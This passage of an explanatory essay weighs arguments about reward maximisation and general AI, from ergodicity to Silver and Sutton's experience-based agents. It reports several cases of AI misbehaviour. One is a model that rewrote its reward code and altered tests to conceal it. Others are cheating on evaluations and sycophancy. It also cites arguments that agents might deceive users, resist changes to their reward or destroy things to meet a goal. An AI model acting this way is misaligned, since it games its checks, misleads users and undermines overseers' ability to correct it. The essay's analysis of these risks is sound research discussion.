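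Expected wealth can also be the right objective for people who share their gains and losses. Suppose three villages stake their whole fleets on this gamble, with independent outcomes, and divide the boats equally after each round. In the long run, each fleet grows by about 1.6% a round, while the fleet of a village playing alone shrinks by about 5%. With more villages, growth approaches the gamble's expected 5%.

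Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, give another example, in which a robot earns 100 points for each delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps, with a 1% chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot, and a safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost certainly be destroyed eventually. The problem is judging one trip at a time, not using expected return. Over 23 or more trips, the safe route has the higher expected total because a destroyed robot makes no more deliveries.

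In less tidy environments, nobody may know which transformation of the reward to use. Baumann and colleagues' 2023 method learns one from data. *Beyond expected value* (2025) instead estimates growth along a single path directly from observed rewards, and lets the designer choose how heavily to weight it against the usual average.

### Does non-ergodic mean unlearnable?

Machine learning usually assumes that the data a system encounters in use come from the same distribution as its training data. *Why machines will still not rule the world* argues that non-ergodic processes break this assumption, so good results in training and testing don't guarantee good performance in use.

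Non-ergodicity alone doesn't have this effect. Suppose fishing is good nine years in ten in half of all bays and one year in ten in the other half, and no bay ever changes type. Good years make up 50% across all bays but 90% or 10% in any single bay, so the process is non-ergodic. Yet its distribution never changes, and a crew that counts good and bad years can identify its bay's type correctly more than 99% of the time after five seasons. Peters's gamble is just as easy to learn, because the coin and the two factors stay the same. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble doesn't generalise to real complex systems. Processes that change in ways past data don't reveal pose the more serious difficulty.

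A system can also be unpredictable in detail but predictable in the ways that matter. Landgrebe and Smith say that water molecules in a bottle at equilibrium move ergodically, but heating or shaking the bottle makes their motion non-ergodic. Nobody can predict the path of each molecule in a kettle, but it is easy to calculate that a 2-kilowatt kettle takes just under three minutes to heat a litre of water from 20 to 100 °C, ignoring heat loss. Degrave and colleagues' plasma controller similarly relied on a simulator that left out much of the plasma's internal behaviour.

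### A reward for conversation

Before the book, Landgrebe and Smith's main test case was conversation. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they argued that a generally intelligent machine must be able to converse about anything, and that no mathematical model can cover human dialogue. They also argued that reinforcement learning can't help, because it needs a program to score results automatically and a conversation has no winner. In social dialogue, they wrote, it is "impossible to define a meaningful reward".

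Landgrebe and Smith criticised Microsoft's chatbot XiaoIce for using the number of conversation turns per session as its measure of success. If a skipper asks whether a storm is coming, a clear answer may end the conversation after two turns, while an evasive chatbot could keep him talking for twelve and score six times as high. They were also unimpressed by a 2016 experiment by Jiwei Li and colleagues that rewarded replies for avoiding dull phrases and repetition and for staying consistent over a few turns. In their view, learning the reward from observed conversations wouldn't work either, because too few patterns repeat often enough.

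Developers have since trained chat systems with rewards learned from human comparisons. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used this method to train InstructGPT. People preferred replies from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen asked people to chat for five minutes with a person and a language model, then decide which was human. Participants judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a persona. Landgrebe and Smith had predicted in 2019 that most people would quickly notice something abnormal about a machine's conversation.

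These results refute the 2019 claim if it means that nobody can define a reward good enough to train a useful chat system, but they don't refute the stronger claim that no score fully captures what makes a conversation good. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much. The company said that an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

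But the stronger reading doesn't rule out general machine intelligence, because training can succeed with an imperfect reward. Chat systems also acquire much of their ability before this training, by learning to predict the next piece of text. That is a mathematical objective too, and it contains no definition of good conversation. Even if Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody can write such a definition, they could be wrong that a machine needs one.

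In 2024, they added that a few exchanges can lead to more possible conversations than there are stars in the universe, so nobody could collect enough training data. But whether the data is enough depends on how much it reveals about new cases, which the number of possibilities alone doesn't determine. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, and programs that have encountered only a tiny fraction of them play better than people.

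### Is an approximation enough?

Rapaport objects that general intelligence may need only an approximate model. People drive without mathematical proof of their safety, so a self-driving car could be useful if it had fewer serious accidents than they do. He adds that a model has to leave things out to be usable, and that people also act on partial models of the world.

Rapaport also separates two meanings of "cannot". The statement that mathematics cannot model complex systems may mean that no known method does so, or that no possible method could. Landgrebe and Smith's argument depends on the second meaning. They compare their claim to Alan Turing's result about the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can decide for every program and input whether the program will eventually stop, but Rapaport finds no comparable proof in their book. The book supports its claim that no future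 mathematics will succeed partly by citing the opinions of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg.

Landgrebe and Smith replied in 2024 that their argument doesn't require a perfect emulation of the mind. They said existing mathematics can't model even the system that lets a foraging parrot master a new situation without trial and error. They attributed this limit to the biological basis of human mathematical ability, and they think this ability can capture regularities but not irregularities.

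This reply doesn't specify how good an approximation would have to be. They also wrote in it that engineers can build a device to meet given requirements only if a mathematical model predicts its behaviour, and that no mathematical model exists of how friction slows car and aircraft tyres. Manufacturers nevertheless design and test tyres successfully, so an engineered product can be reliable without a complete model of how it works.

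### Coping with a storm

Simon raises a related dilemma. If coping with a complex environment such as a hurricane requires an adequate model of it, people don't really cope, since their models are often badly wrong. If rough models are enough, a machine could use them too.

Simon also made this point in another article. Landgrebe and Smith replied, agreeing that the argument he described was flawed but denying that it was theirs. They think people cope because the brain is not a computer. *Why machines will still not rule the world* repeats that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and defines intelligence as this ability. That doesn't explain why a machine with imperfect models couldn't respond just as well.

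Simon also distinguishes copying one particular brain from building something of the same type. Meteorologists may be unable to predict exactly where a particular hurricane will come ashore, but they can simulate a realistic hurricane. Similarly, a machine could have human-level intelligence without matching any person's thoughts.

He suggests that digital systems might themselves have the seven properties. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells follows a few simple rules and produces elaborate patterns. Neural network training can also be non-ergodic, because it can get stuck in one region of possible settings. Landgrebe and Smith replied that a program can produce output like a complex system's without being one. But if the output is good enough, it is unclear why the machine would need to be a complex system.

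### Neural networks and simulated brains

Some defenders of general machine intelligence cite theorems showing that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region. *Why machines will still not rule the world* correctly points out that these theorems don't show that training will find the right network. The theorems also assume a fixed function, but the right response may change as society changes. These limits weaken one argument for general machine intelligence, but they don't show that training must fail.

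Another defence appeals to the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. The brain is a physical system, so a computer could in principle simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith, who are materialists, accept that the brain is physical. But they note that the principle is a conjecture, and that using it would require the equations and initial state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles and of the environment. They add that even an exact simulation of one brain wouldn't predict an open environment.

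That last objection requires more of a machine than of a person. An exact simulation of an experienced skipper could handle a storm as well as he does without predicting the weather any better. Landgrebe and Smith's thesis is that nobody can obtain the necessary models in practice, and they write that this is compatible with simulation being possible in principle. Their thesis is closer to Rapaport's first meaning of "cannot" than to a mathematical proof of impossibility.

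### Can machines handle unfamiliar problems?

Landgrebe and Smith also argue that high test scores are weak evidence of general ability. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after finding serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited. Some models could also reproduce reference solutions, which suggests that the answers were in their training data. Leading models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a newer test designed to limit this problem, when it was released, compared with over 70% for similar models on the older test. Part of this gap is due to the new tasks being harder.

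*Why machines will still not rule the world* acknowledges that flawed tests can't prove general machine intelligence impossible. But it makes the stronger prediction that, in tests with new material, machines will fail to cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". A token is a short piece of text or other data that a language model processes as a unit.

Recent results count against a literal reading of this prediction. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out how to act in unfamiliar, game-like environments, all of which people can solve. When the test launched in March 2026, the best score from a leading model was 0.50%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test.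 The same model scored 99.9% on a different harness, which used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The 62.7% score is the fairer one for comparing models, and the gap shows how much the harness affects the result. The environments may resemble games in the training data, and the foundation does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very difficult mathematics problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that the best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared it saturated. The two scores are not directly comparable, because Epoch had corrected the test and reduced this tier from 50 problems to 43. OpenAI also funded the original test and had access to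 many of its problems and solutions. Landgrebe and Smith would also expect mathematics to suit a computer, since its rules don't change.

These results make it hard to argue that machines fail whenever the exact material is new. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that the problems were still similar to the training data, but they would then need a way to measure similarity before seeing the results. Otherwise, they could explain away any success. Neither test shows that a machine can manage an economy whose participants change their behaviour in response to the machine.

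### A world bigger than the agent

Some reinforcement learning researchers also accept that the world is too complex for an agent to model fully, but conclude instead that the agent has to act on limited understanding and keep learning. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes the big world hypothesis, which Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, the agent in many decision problems is "orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". Javed and Sutton expect this to remain true even as computers become much more powerful.

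A small agent also has to choose what to remember. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) argue that such an agent can't store everything, so designers must help it take in, keep and discard the right information. *The World Is Bigger!* studies agents that are part of the environment they are trying to predict. This limits them whatever their capacity, so adding more doesn't remove the need to adapt.

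For example, suppose a fishing bank yields 10 tonnes a year for 20 years, then falls permanently to 4 because a warm current has moved. Another bank always yields 6. An agent that goes by the average of all its past catches takes more than 40 years after the drop to switch banks. An agent that averages only the last five years switches after four. Forgetting is useful here, although an agent with a five-year memory might forget a dangerous storm that comes once in twenty years.

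Continual learning can fail if the world changes faster than the agent learns, or if a single mistake permanently collapses the stock. But people face the same limits, so these limits don't show that machines can't reach human ability.

### The weakest step

The weakest step in the argument is the inference from the lack of a complete model to the impossibility of general machine intelligence. It assumes that a machine must emulate the human system, and neither the book's critics nor its authors, in their replies, give a good reason to accept this. People cope with storms and strangers using partial models, and machines have learned to converse and solve unfamiliar puzzles without emulating a brain. These successes show that the lack of a complete model doesn't rule out general machine intelligence, though they don't prove that it is achievable.

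Landgrebe and Smith's warning about changing environments still holds. Past data can't guarantee that a machine will perform well when the process that produced the data changes, particularly when people change that process by responding to the machine. Like Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge, this is a reason to doubt that a central planner could optimise an economy once and then leave it to run.

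Continual learning can update a machine's predictions without updating its reward. If warmer water drives away the cod and brings in sardines, an agent rewarded for catching cod may learn where the last cod are and send the whole fleet after them. The villagers might prefer to protect the cod and fish for sardines, but they would have to change the reward for the agent to pursue that goal.

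## Is maximising reward a route to general intelligence?

An agent needs considerable skill to find the last cod in a warming sea, though the villagers may no longer want it to. Silver and colleagues base their reward-is-enough hypothesis on cases like this, in which an agent needs many abilities to earn a simple reward because the environment is complicated.

### A squirrel, a kitchen robot and round pebbles

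"Reward is Enough" gives examples of agents that need memory, language or social skill to maximise rewards that don't specify those abilities. The first is a squirrel that acts to keep its hunger low. It must tell good nuts from bad ones, control its paws, decide where to bury its stores, remember where they are and bluff other squirrels about the location. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would similarly need to recognise dirty dishes, infer from conversation that a mess is coming and persuade children to make less of it.

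Researchers have usually given each ability its own objective, such as labelling pictures correctly. Silver and colleagues argue that a single objective, maximising reward, explains what each ability is for and how the abilities fit together. For example, the danger of misidentifying a crocodile depends on whether the animal that sees it is walking or swimming.

Silver and colleagues argue that any agent that earns a high reward in a rich enough environment must have these abilities, and they conjecture that agents can acquire them through trial and error. They offer no guarantee of how much experience this would take, and they acknowledge that learning fails in some artificial environments. They also allow for innate knowledge, since a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn.

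A robot that learns by maximising reward gets almost all its information from the environment rather than from the reward. Suppose an inspector scores the kitchen from 1 to 8 once a day, and the robot's camera records a million bits a second. The score carries at most 3 bits a day, while the camera delivers about 86 billion. Much of the camera data is repetitive, but it contains nearly everything the robot can learn about plates, spills and toddlers.

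This is why Silver and colleagues expect many different rewards to produce similar abilities. They suggest that an agent rewarded with 1 for each round pebble might need to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and even build a corporation. But if almost any reward can produce ability, an agent's ability is not evidence that its reward represents anyone's values well. A well-run pebble company, for example, could still strip the beach that protects a village from storms.

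### Shortcuts and elastic definitions

Glukhov (2022) points out in *Reward is not enough* that a robot could also maximise cleanliness by destroying every source of mess, including the dishes, the pets and the family. He argues that designers must supply constraints from outside, because a robot can't safely learn by trial and error that it must not kill. Designers must then recheck the constraints for each new pet, utensil or toddler.

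A robot rewarded for keeping a family's kitchen clean could lock the kitchen so that nobody uses it. This is mainly an objection to using cleanliness to represent what the family wants, since a robot that outwitted the family would still be intelligent. But the shortcut also weakens the argument that maximising reward leads to general intelligence, because locking the kitchen takes no language or tact with children. A reward requires a wide range of abilities only if the environment offers no easier way to earn it.

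Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), calls the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless". He complains that Silver and colleagues offer no specific evidence and keep repeating that observed behaviour is consistent with it. Silver and colleagues themselves note that a designer can choose a reward to induce any behaviour, so consistency alone is weak support for the hypothesis.

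In Glukhov's examples from economics, typical innovators can expect to gain little or nothing, and many criminals would earn more from other work. If reward means money, maximising it doesn't explain what these people do. If it also includes a sense of calling and anything else that might motivate them, no behaviour could count against the hypothesis. The hypothesis is easier to test on machines, because the designer knows the reward and can check which abilities develop.

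### Several training signals in one brain

In the 2021 essay *Reward Is Not Enough*, the researcher Steven Byrnes argues that brains do not learn from a single reward. One of his examples is a young bird that must divide its time between foraging and practising its song. Suppose foraging earns a steady reward of 0.5, and song quality runs from 0 to 1 but starts at 0.1. If practice earns a reward equal to the song's quality, the bird forages instead and never improves. If practice earns 1 minus the quality, the bird practises but learns to sing badly.

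Two reward signals solve the problem. The part of the brain that controls the song gets a higher reward for better singing, and the part that allocates time gets a higher reward for practising when the song is poor. According to Byrnes, evolution arrived at this solution.

Perception needs separate training too. Byrnes imagines a camper who wakes up to find a huge spider running towards him. If every part of his brain then changed to make the experience less likely to recur, he might stop camping, but he might also stop recognising spiders. Byrnes thinks brains avoid such wishful thinking by training low-level perception on prediction instead of reward.

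His main complaint is that Silver and colleagues don't clearly distinguish evolution from learning within a lifetime. Nobody disputes that evolution produced intelligence by selecting for reproductive success, but within a lifetime, brains combine several training signals with circuits that don't learn at all. Silver and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, since they let an agent learn from predictions and from internal rewards that differ from the designer's goal. Then a single reward measures the whole agent's performance but need not train every part of it. This makes the hypothesis easier to defend but leaves much of the agent's design open.

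Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) also argue from biology in *Scalar reward is not enough*. An animal needs to respond to pain immediately but can go hungry for hours. It has several separate sensors just for regulating salt intake. One brain region may convert different needs to a common scale, but the relative weight of each need changes when the animal is hungry or thirsty.

A scalar reward can account for shifting needs if the state records them, so the biological evidence is more persuasive about learning than about what a scalar reward can represent. Evolution selected for reproduction alone but produced animals with many drives, perhaps because frequent signals about food and pain are much easier to learn from than a rare signal about offspring.

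### Vector rewards for general agents

Vamplew and colleagues want designers to give general agents a vector reward, with a separate number for each objective, and a utility function for choosing between the results. For example, an agent could learn three policies for the fishery and record each one's expected income and fish stock separately.

| Policy | Income | Fish stock | Score with equal weights | Score if stock counts double |
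|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 13 | 19 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 12 | 21 |

With equal weights, the agent chooses B. If the village later decides that the stock should count double, the agent can switch to C at once. An agent that learned only the scores in the fourth column knows that A and C both score 12, but it cannot tell which is better under the new weights without more experience.

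Vamplew and colleagues also expect vector rewards to make agents safer. The agent can explain a decision by stating how much of one objective it gave up for another, and people can review and adjust that trade-off. It can also recognise a trade-off it has never faced, such as one between production and a parrot loose in a factory, and ask a person or shut down. They worry about the pebble collector because its single reward gives it no reason to stop.

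Silver and colleagues answered multi-objective critics in their original paper. They wrote that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and that a solution to the general problem also solves special cases, while specialised solutions usually don't generalise. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a scalar reward is the special case, because it is a vector with one entry. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall Sutton telling them in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

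A scalar reward can handle many objectives, apart from the formal exceptions discussed earlier, such as limits on averages. A vector agent can also handle a single objective, so generality doesn't settle this dispute. The stronger argument for vectors is practical. Suppose the village wants to maximise its income while ending the year with at least 100 coins in the harbour fund. The fund may pass 100 in June and fall below it by October, so a simple scalar scheme gives no reward until December. A vector agent receives the weekly changes in both income and the fund, and can learn from them throughout the year.

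Vector methods usually need more computation, and they can't protect anything the designers leave out of the vector. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley estimate that these methods make up less than 1% of reinforcement learning research. Vamplew and colleagues accept that agents with a scalar reward could acquire knowledge and learn to imitate others, so much of their argument is about which kind of general agent people should build.

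### Does a trained agent pursue its reward?

In 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that reward shapes a trained agent without necessarily becoming its goal. Many training methods adjust a neural network's parameters θ (theta) after each action in roughly this way:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; (G - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the network gives to action a in state s, G is the return that followed, and b is the return expected beforehand. The last factor is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. The update moves in that direction if the return is higher than expected, and in the opposite direction if it is lower. The return determines only the size and sign of the change. The network doesn't have to receive it as an input or represent it.

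Suppose an agent is rewarded for sailing to cod, and the cod always gather near a lighthouse during training. Sailing to the cod and sailing to the lighthouse then earn the same return, so training can produce either goal. Lauro Langosco and colleagues found a case like this in 2022. They trained agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents usually ran past it to the end.

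Other evidence suggests that reward can become the goal. Some programs use reward directly when they choose actions. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, for example, learns to predict rewards and plans with those predictions. Turner's argument applies less well to such programs than to networks that output an action without planning.

Language models can also learn to seek reward. In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks with rewards it could exploit, beginning with flattery. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of them it also altered tests to hide the change. A model without this training never rewrote the code in 100,000 trials.

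Rewriting the reward code has little purpose except to get more reward, so it is better evidence of reward-seeking than ordinary cheating is. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests, for instance, could come from a learned habit of passing tests by any means. But Denison's model tampered in only 0.14% of trials, even after training designed to encourage such behaviour. Reward can therefore become a model's goal, but neither theory nor experiment shows that this must happen.

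Training on reward could therefore produce intelligence, as the reward-is-enough hypothesis proposes, even in an agent whose goal is something other than reward. However, a perfect reward function would not guarantee that the agent has the right goal, which matters for safety.

### From board games to mathematics

AlphaZero was Silver and colleagues' main evidence in 2021. It started with the rules of chess and no human games, and played 44 million games against itself. In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, it won 155 and lost 6. The same method produced different skills in Go and in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

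The board games AlphaZero plays have fixed rules, and a computer can simulate them perfectly at high speed. AlphaZero therefore shows that a simple reward can produce many skills within a game, but it is little evidence about whether such a reward can produce language or social skill, which board games don't require.

Language models allowed researchers to test this idea more broadly. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a program could check. The training rewarded only correct answers and the right format. On a demanding American mathematics competition from 2024, the model's success rate with one attempt per problem rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek used no worked examples of reasoning in this stage, but reported that the model's answers grew longer and that it began to recheck its steps.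 Other researchers later found that the original model, before this training, already did some rechecking.

For each problem, the model generated 16 answers, and training compared each answer's reward with the group's average. If four answers are correct and receive 1, while the rest receive 0, the average is 0.25. The correct answers are 0.75 above it and become more likely, while the others are 0.25 below it and become less likely. If all 16 are wrong, they receive the same reward for correctness, so that reward doesn't change the model. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of getting at least one correct answer in a group.

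The method therefore works only if the model already succeeds sometimes. DeepSeek had first trained its model to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of text, much of it written by people. According to a later description, the reinforcement learning used about 5.3 million answers. Because a pass or fail carries at most one bit, the rewards for correctness contained less than 0.7 megabytes of information. The squirrel learns about nuts by handling them, but R1-Zero received only problems and rewards in this stage. Any mathematical knowledge it could not work out for itself had to come from the text it was first trained on.

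DeepSeek's comparison shows how much the starting point matters. A smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 47.0% on the same competition after similar training. It scored 72.6% when trained instead to imitate answers from R1, a more polished successor to R1-Zero.

A 2025 experiment by Rulin Shao and colleagues suggests that pretraining contributes even more. When they trained a mathematical language model from the Qwen family with rewards for correct answers, its score on a standard test rose by 29.1 percentage points. With rewards assigned at random, it still rose by 21.4 points. The training seems to have made the model use methods it had already learned, such as writing out calculations as computer code. Random rewards did little for models from other families, and some of the test problems may have been in Qwen's training data, so the result doesn't apply to language models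 in general.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University asked in 2025 whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. They compared models before and after training, counting a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts was correct. Suppose the original model solves an easy problem 20% of the time and a hard one 1% of the time, while the trained model solves the easy problem 90% of the time and the hard one never. The trained model does better with one attempt at each problem, but with several hundred attempts the original will probably solve both problems and the trained model only the easy one.

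| Model | Average solved with 1 attempt | Average solved with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.5% | 96% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and often overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The original models could also solve almost every problem that the trained models could. By contrast, training a model to imitate a stronger one did enable it to solve new problems.

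Many attempts also give a model more chances to be right by luck. The answers in the competition that DeepSeek used are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked some solutions to the hardest problems by hand and found valid reasoning for most of those problems. Xumeng Wen and colleagues used another language model to check the reasoning, and counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model still outperformed the version from before training on that competition, even with many attempts. This result depends on how reliably the checking model detects errors.

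Longer and more varied training may also matter. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including mathematics, code and logic puzzles. It learned to solve some kinds of puzzle that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weak. On some mathematics problems, the trained model's range of solutions was narrower than the starting model's, as Yue and colleagues had found.

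Lifan Yuan and colleagues examined the question more directly with invented functions that rearranged strings of letters. They first taught a model what each function did, then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions. The model could then solve longer combinations that it had not practised. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the two-function problems didn't have this effect.

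Together, these studies suggest that reinforcement learning can build new skills out of existing ones, but that short training on familiar problems mostly makes a model more reliable. The studies used fairly small models, so they don't show what longer training does to the largest current ones. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar puzzles don't show this either, because outsiders can't separate the effects of reward and pretraining.

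### Rewards from measured consequences

Silver and Sutton want agents to depend much less on human text. In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", published in April 2025, they propose agents that learn continuously from their own actions over months or years. They object to rewards based on how people rate an answer before anyone has tried it, because an agent trained this way can't discover ideas that its judges underrate. They prefer rewards based on measured consequences, such as exam results for a language tutor, carbon dioxide levels for a climate project or a person's report of how a cake tasted.

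Users would choose a goal in ordinary language, and a neural network would turn measurements into a reward. The user's feedback would then adjust the network. Suppose someone wants to get fitter, and the reward is 1 for every 1,000 steps plus 1 for every hour of sleep. Early morning runs lead to 12,000 steps and 6 hours of sleep, for a reward of 18. Shorter runs later in the day lead to 9,000 steps and 8 hours, for a reward of 17, so the agent recommends the early runs. If the user complains of exhaustion, the system might double the weight on sleep. The rewards become 24 and 25, and the agent recommends the later runs instead.

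Silver and Sutton argue that this kind of correction could also prevent disasters. If an agent started to turn the world into paperclips, people would show concern, and the system would change the reward before the agent used up the Earth's resources.

In a reply the same month, Byrnes argued that the proposal leaves the central safety problem unsolved. An agent rewarded for a user's approval has a reason to get it by whatever works, including deception and pressure. The fitness agent, for example, could keep recommending early runs if it persuaded the user that exhaustion was a sign of progress. An agent that cares about its present reward also has a reason to prevent changes to it. Byrnes expects such strategies to become more likely as agents become more capable.

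His objection doesn't apply to every system with adjustable rewards. A weak agent may be unable to manipulate anyone, and Turner's argument implies that a trained agent might not care about its reward. But Silver and Sutton want agents that surpass people, and their safeguard depends on people noticing harm and the agent not interfering. If either condition fails, the guarantee is lost, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found for periodic correction.

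### Silver's company

Silver is now trying to build such agents at Ineffable Intelligence, a London company whose stated aim is an "endlessly learning superintelligence". He left Google DeepMind because he considers language models fundamentally limited by their reliance on human knowledge, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária* reports that he has compared human data to a fossil fuel that provided a shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable source.

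Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round in Europe (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*). The new cofounders include three people who worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. In June, the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, including Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*).

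The money and staff show that investors and experienced researchers take the idea seriously, but they are not evidence that it works. Press coverage up to September 2026 describes funding, hiring and computing but no experimental results. Sutton and Khurram Javed have started a similar venture, Oak Lab. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they consider synthetic data "a big mistake" and want agents to learn continuously from their own experience.

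Both companies have to find an environment rich enough to require general intelligence. According to the McGill lecture slides on the 2021 paper, the natural world is one, but most environments used in reinforcement learning are far too simple. A simulator contains only what its designers put there or what follows from its rules, while real-world experience is slow to gather and some mistakes are permanent.

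If an agent learned language or social skill from a simple reward without training on human text, that would be strong evidence for the hypothesis. Failure would be harder to interpret, because Silver and colleagues set no limit on how much experience an agent might need.
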